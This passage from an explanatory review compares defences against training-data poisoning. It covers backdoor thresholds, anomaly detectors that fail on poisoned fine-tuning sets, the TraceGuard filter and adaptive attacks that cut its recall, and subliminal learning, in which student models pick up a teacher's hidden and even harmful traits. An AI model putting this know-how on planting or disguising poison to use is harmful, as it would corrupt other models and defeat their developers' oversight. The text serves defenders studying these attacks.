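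Because the number of poisoned documents needed is fixed, a defender can also estimate what share of them a filter must catch. One hundred documents were too few to plant the gibberish backdoor, so a filter that removed 150 of the 250 would probably have prevented it. That is a recall of 60%, which is low compared with the image experiments. If an attacker planted 1,000 documents, the filter would need a recall of 90%.

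Training on separate slices, as Cretu and colleagues did with network traffic, looks more promising for web text than for photographs. If a defender divided the 100 million documents at random into ten parts, each part would have 10 million documents, enough to train a small language model. About 25 of them would be poisoned, probably too few to teach a model the backdoor. A model with 600 million parameters takes roughly a twentieth as much compute per token as one with 13 billion, so training ten such models, each on a tenth of the corpus, would take about 5% as much compute as training the large model once. Scoring the documents would take additional compute.

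These small models would give gibberish a very high loss, but they would also give a high loss to tables of chemical data or pages in a rare language. A fluent poisoned document might have a high loss only at the point where the trigger takes effect. The defender could instead look for documents whose loss falls sharply when a model trains on the whole corpus instead of a tenth of it, because planted documents help a model predict one another, but the LaPerm pages do too. Souly and colleagues did not test any filter, and they leave defences to future work.

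Anthropic thinks the defender has a slight advantage because the defender acts after the attacker has chosen the poisoned documents. The attacker may also have trouble getting the documents into the training set.

### A test on fine-tuning examples

Fine-tuning sets are much smaller, so poison usually makes up a larger share of them. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) tested filters on a mixture of 5,040 ordinary mathematics examples and 100 poisoned ones. The poison was meant to make the trained model reveal other contributors' questions.

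They tried three anomaly detectors for text. CVDD learns a set of vectors that describe normal text, DATE learns by solving exercises built from the text itself, and SIK converts text embeddings into a form meant to make anomalies easier to find. They ran each detector on the instructions alone, the responses alone, and the two together. They also had a language model judge each complete example on criteria such as relevance, safety and privacy, for a total of ten configurations.

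The researchers set the three detectors to flag 2% of the examples, roughly the share that was actually poisoned. A real defender wouldn't know that share. The researchers also removed duplicate texts before running the detectors.

| Filter | Text examined | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVDD | responses | 36.9% | 38.8% |
| CVDD | instructions and responses | 13.6% | 14.3% |
| DATE | instructions | 2.0% | 40.0% |
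| SIK | responses | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Language-model judge | instructions and responses | 1.7% | 4.1% |
| Five other configurations | various | 0% | 0% |

Five of the ten configurations in Furukawa and Oprea's table found no poison, although they write that most found none. Of the other five, SIK and the judge did no better than picking examples at random, which would give a precision of about 2%. The best configuration missed more than 60% of the poison.

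The judge failed because it read each example separately, and the poisoned examples were well-written, relevant mathematics with no harmful content. The anomaly detectors did compare each example with the rest, but they looked for unusual text, and the poison resembled ordinary text. The researchers had not designed the poison to evade these filters.

Removing duplicates may have hidden a useful clue. DATE's result for instructions is consistent with it flagging two poisoned instructions out of only five distinct ones that remained. If so, the 100 poisoned examples shared a few instructions, and counting repeated instructions might have exposed the group, though an attacker could respond by varying the wording. The test did not include clustering or held-out scoring, so it doesn't show whether either would have done better.

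### Agreement among several rankings

*TraceGuard* looks for the phrases or false associations that planted examples tend to share, instead of for unusual examples. The filter works on images paired with text, in five steps:

1. Use existing encoders to turn every image and every text into an embedding.
2. Score each example on six features. Four measure whether an example's neighbours among the images match its neighbours among the texts. The other two measure how often its phrases recur in the dataset, and whether deleting a phrase would make the text fit the image's neighbours better.
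3. Combine the scores into five rankings, and count how many of them place each example in the top 10%.
4. Use these counts to choose how much of the dataset to remove.
5. Refine the selection, for instance by finding other examples that share an uncommon phrase with many of those selected.

One of the features takes the $k$ images most similar to image $i$ and averages the similarity between their captions and the caption of $i$:

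$$S(i) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{j \in N(i)} \langle e(y_i), e(y_j) \rangle,$$

where $N(i)$ is the set of neighbouring images, $y_i$ is a caption and $e(y_i)$ is its embedding. A photograph of a dog with the caption "cat" would get a low score, because the captions of similar photographs mention dogs. The eight correctly labelled cats with yellow squares would pass this particular test.

In the fourth step, the filter compares different shares $p$ of the dataset to remove, starting with the most suspicious examples. For each share, it computes the contrast $c$, which is the average count among the examples it would remove minus the average count among the rest. It picks the share with the highest value of $p(c - 2)$, as long as the contrast is at least 1. Suppose the contrast is 4 for the top 1%, 3.5 for the top 5% and 2.5 for the top 10%. The three values are 0.02, 0.075 and 0.05, so the filter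 initially selects 5%. The defender doesn't need to estimate how many examples are poisoned.

The developers tested 19 attacks. On average, the filter removed 98.4% of the poison and 5.4% of the clean examples. The best rival filter removed 46.9% of the poison and 23.0% of the clean examples. Against models trained on the filtered data, 13 of the 19 attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time. One of the other six still succeeded 4.2% of the time, but removing the same number of random examples instead left its success rate above 87%.

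Removing most of the poisoned examples did not always stop the attack. In one case, the filter removed 91.3% of them, but the attack's success rate was 94.0% after filtering, compared with 93.1% before. Removing all of them would have cut the success rate to under 2%.

The developers also simulated attackers who knew exactly how the filter worked. Against one attack, changing both the images and the wording reduced the filter's recall to 1%. But the change also weakened the attack, whose success rate without any filter fell from 87.4% to 8.1%. This supports the idea that hiding the poison weakens its effect. For a second attack, however, changing the wording cut recall to 12.7% and raised the success rate after filtering from 1.6% to 16.5%.

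Two other tests matter more for web-scale text. In the first, the developers lowered the poisoned share for one attack, and the filter missed the poison at all four rates they tried below 5%. In the largest model of Souly and colleagues, poison made up only 0.00016% of the text. In the second test, the filter removed 5% to 10% of datasets that contained no poison, and 20% of one that combined several clean sources. A filter that wrongly removed 5.4% of a corpus of 100 million documents would discard 5.4 million clean ones.

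The tests all involved images. The filter compares two parts of each example, and plain web pages have only one. Fine-tuning examples have an instruction and a response, so a similar filter could check whether examples with similar instructions also have similar responses.

### Training a detector on known attacks

Gupta and Passerone describe how developers select web images and propose a detector that checks the selected images before training. It uses ImageBind, an existing model with 1.2 billion parameters, to compute an embedding for each image. An ordinary classifier then learns to distinguish the embeddings of normal images from those of deliberately altered ones.

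The researchers used 500 normal images and 500 altered ones for training and initial testing. The best of four types of classifier labelled every test image correctly, even when trained on only 100 of the 1,000 images. The wider evaluation used 176,200 images from three datasets and three methods of altering them, though the researchers made only 100 examples for two of the methods.

Perfect accuracy on the first test is less impressive than it sounds, because the altered images were designed to fool a classifier that was already trained. They reduced its accuracy from almost 100% to about 9%, but that does not establish how much harm they would do as training data. The alterations were also not designed to fool the detector, so the test does not measure how well it would handle an adaptive attack.

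The detector is also closer to a local check than a global method. Once trained, it classifies each image separately, and it needs examples of the kind of attack it is meant to find. Gupta and Passerone suggest adding a new detector for each new attack, but this would help only after someone had identified the attack.

### Traits spread through a whole dataset

A dataset can also change a model's behaviour without containing any example that looks wrong. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a language model to love owls, then had it write lists of numbers. They discarded any output that broke a strict number format. When they fine-tuned a second copy of the original model on the remaining lists, it became much more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal.

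Student models also picked up harmful tendencies from a badly behaved teacher model, even after the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations, such as 666. Traits also passed through computer code and written reasoning about mathematics problems. A developer could therefore transmit an unwanted trait by accident when training one model on another's output.

Cloud and colleagues tried to detect the traits in the data by asking language models to classify examples, and by placing examples in a model's prompt to see whether it would pick up the trait. Neither method worked reliably, and the researchers found no signs of the traits when they read examples themselves. This is good evidence that a filter that judges content one example at a time can miss such a trait.

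The experiment did not test clustering or cross-validation, but both would probably work poorly on its data. Every example came from the same teacher, so there is no clean majority for bad examples to differ from. Each fold would contain the same faint pattern, so a model trained on four folds would predict the fifth without unusual errors. If only part of a dataset came from the teacher, clustering might separate that part by its style, but the defender would still not know that it carried a trait.

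Transmission depends on the teacher and student models being related. Numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano affected a student based on GPT-4.1 nano but not one based on Qwen2.5, a model from another developer. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o affected each other, probably because both came from the same partly trained model.

Cloud and colleagues also prove that, if the teacher and the student start from the same weights, one small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher. A simplified version shows why. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the student's by a small amount $\delta$, and let $J$ be the matrix that describes how the model's outputs change with its weights. The two models' outputs then differ by about $J\delta$. If the student learns by reducing the squared difference, a training step of size $\eta$ changes its weights by about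 $\eta J^\top J \delta$. The part of this change that points towards the teacher is proportional to

$$\delta^\top \left(\eta J^\top J \delta\right) = \eta \lVert J\delta \rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

This can't be negative, whatever the training text is about. Training on numbers can therefore move the student towards the teacher in general, including its preference for owls. If the two models started from unrelated weights, $\delta$ would not be small and the argument would fail.

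The theorem doesn't show how strong the effect will be after many steps of ordinary training. *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the study, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026). According to Nature Asia, the researchers acknowledge that the mechanism is still unclear and that traits such as a favourite animal are very simple. Other researchers have found the effect in Gemma-3-4B, according to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), whose title attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less computing power because it trains only a small set of added weights. If that is right, the risk depends on both the choice of teacher and how developers fine-tune the student.

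Recording which model wrote a dataset would be more useful here than examining the numbers more closely. With that record, a developer can check the model's behaviour and avoid using its output to train a related model.
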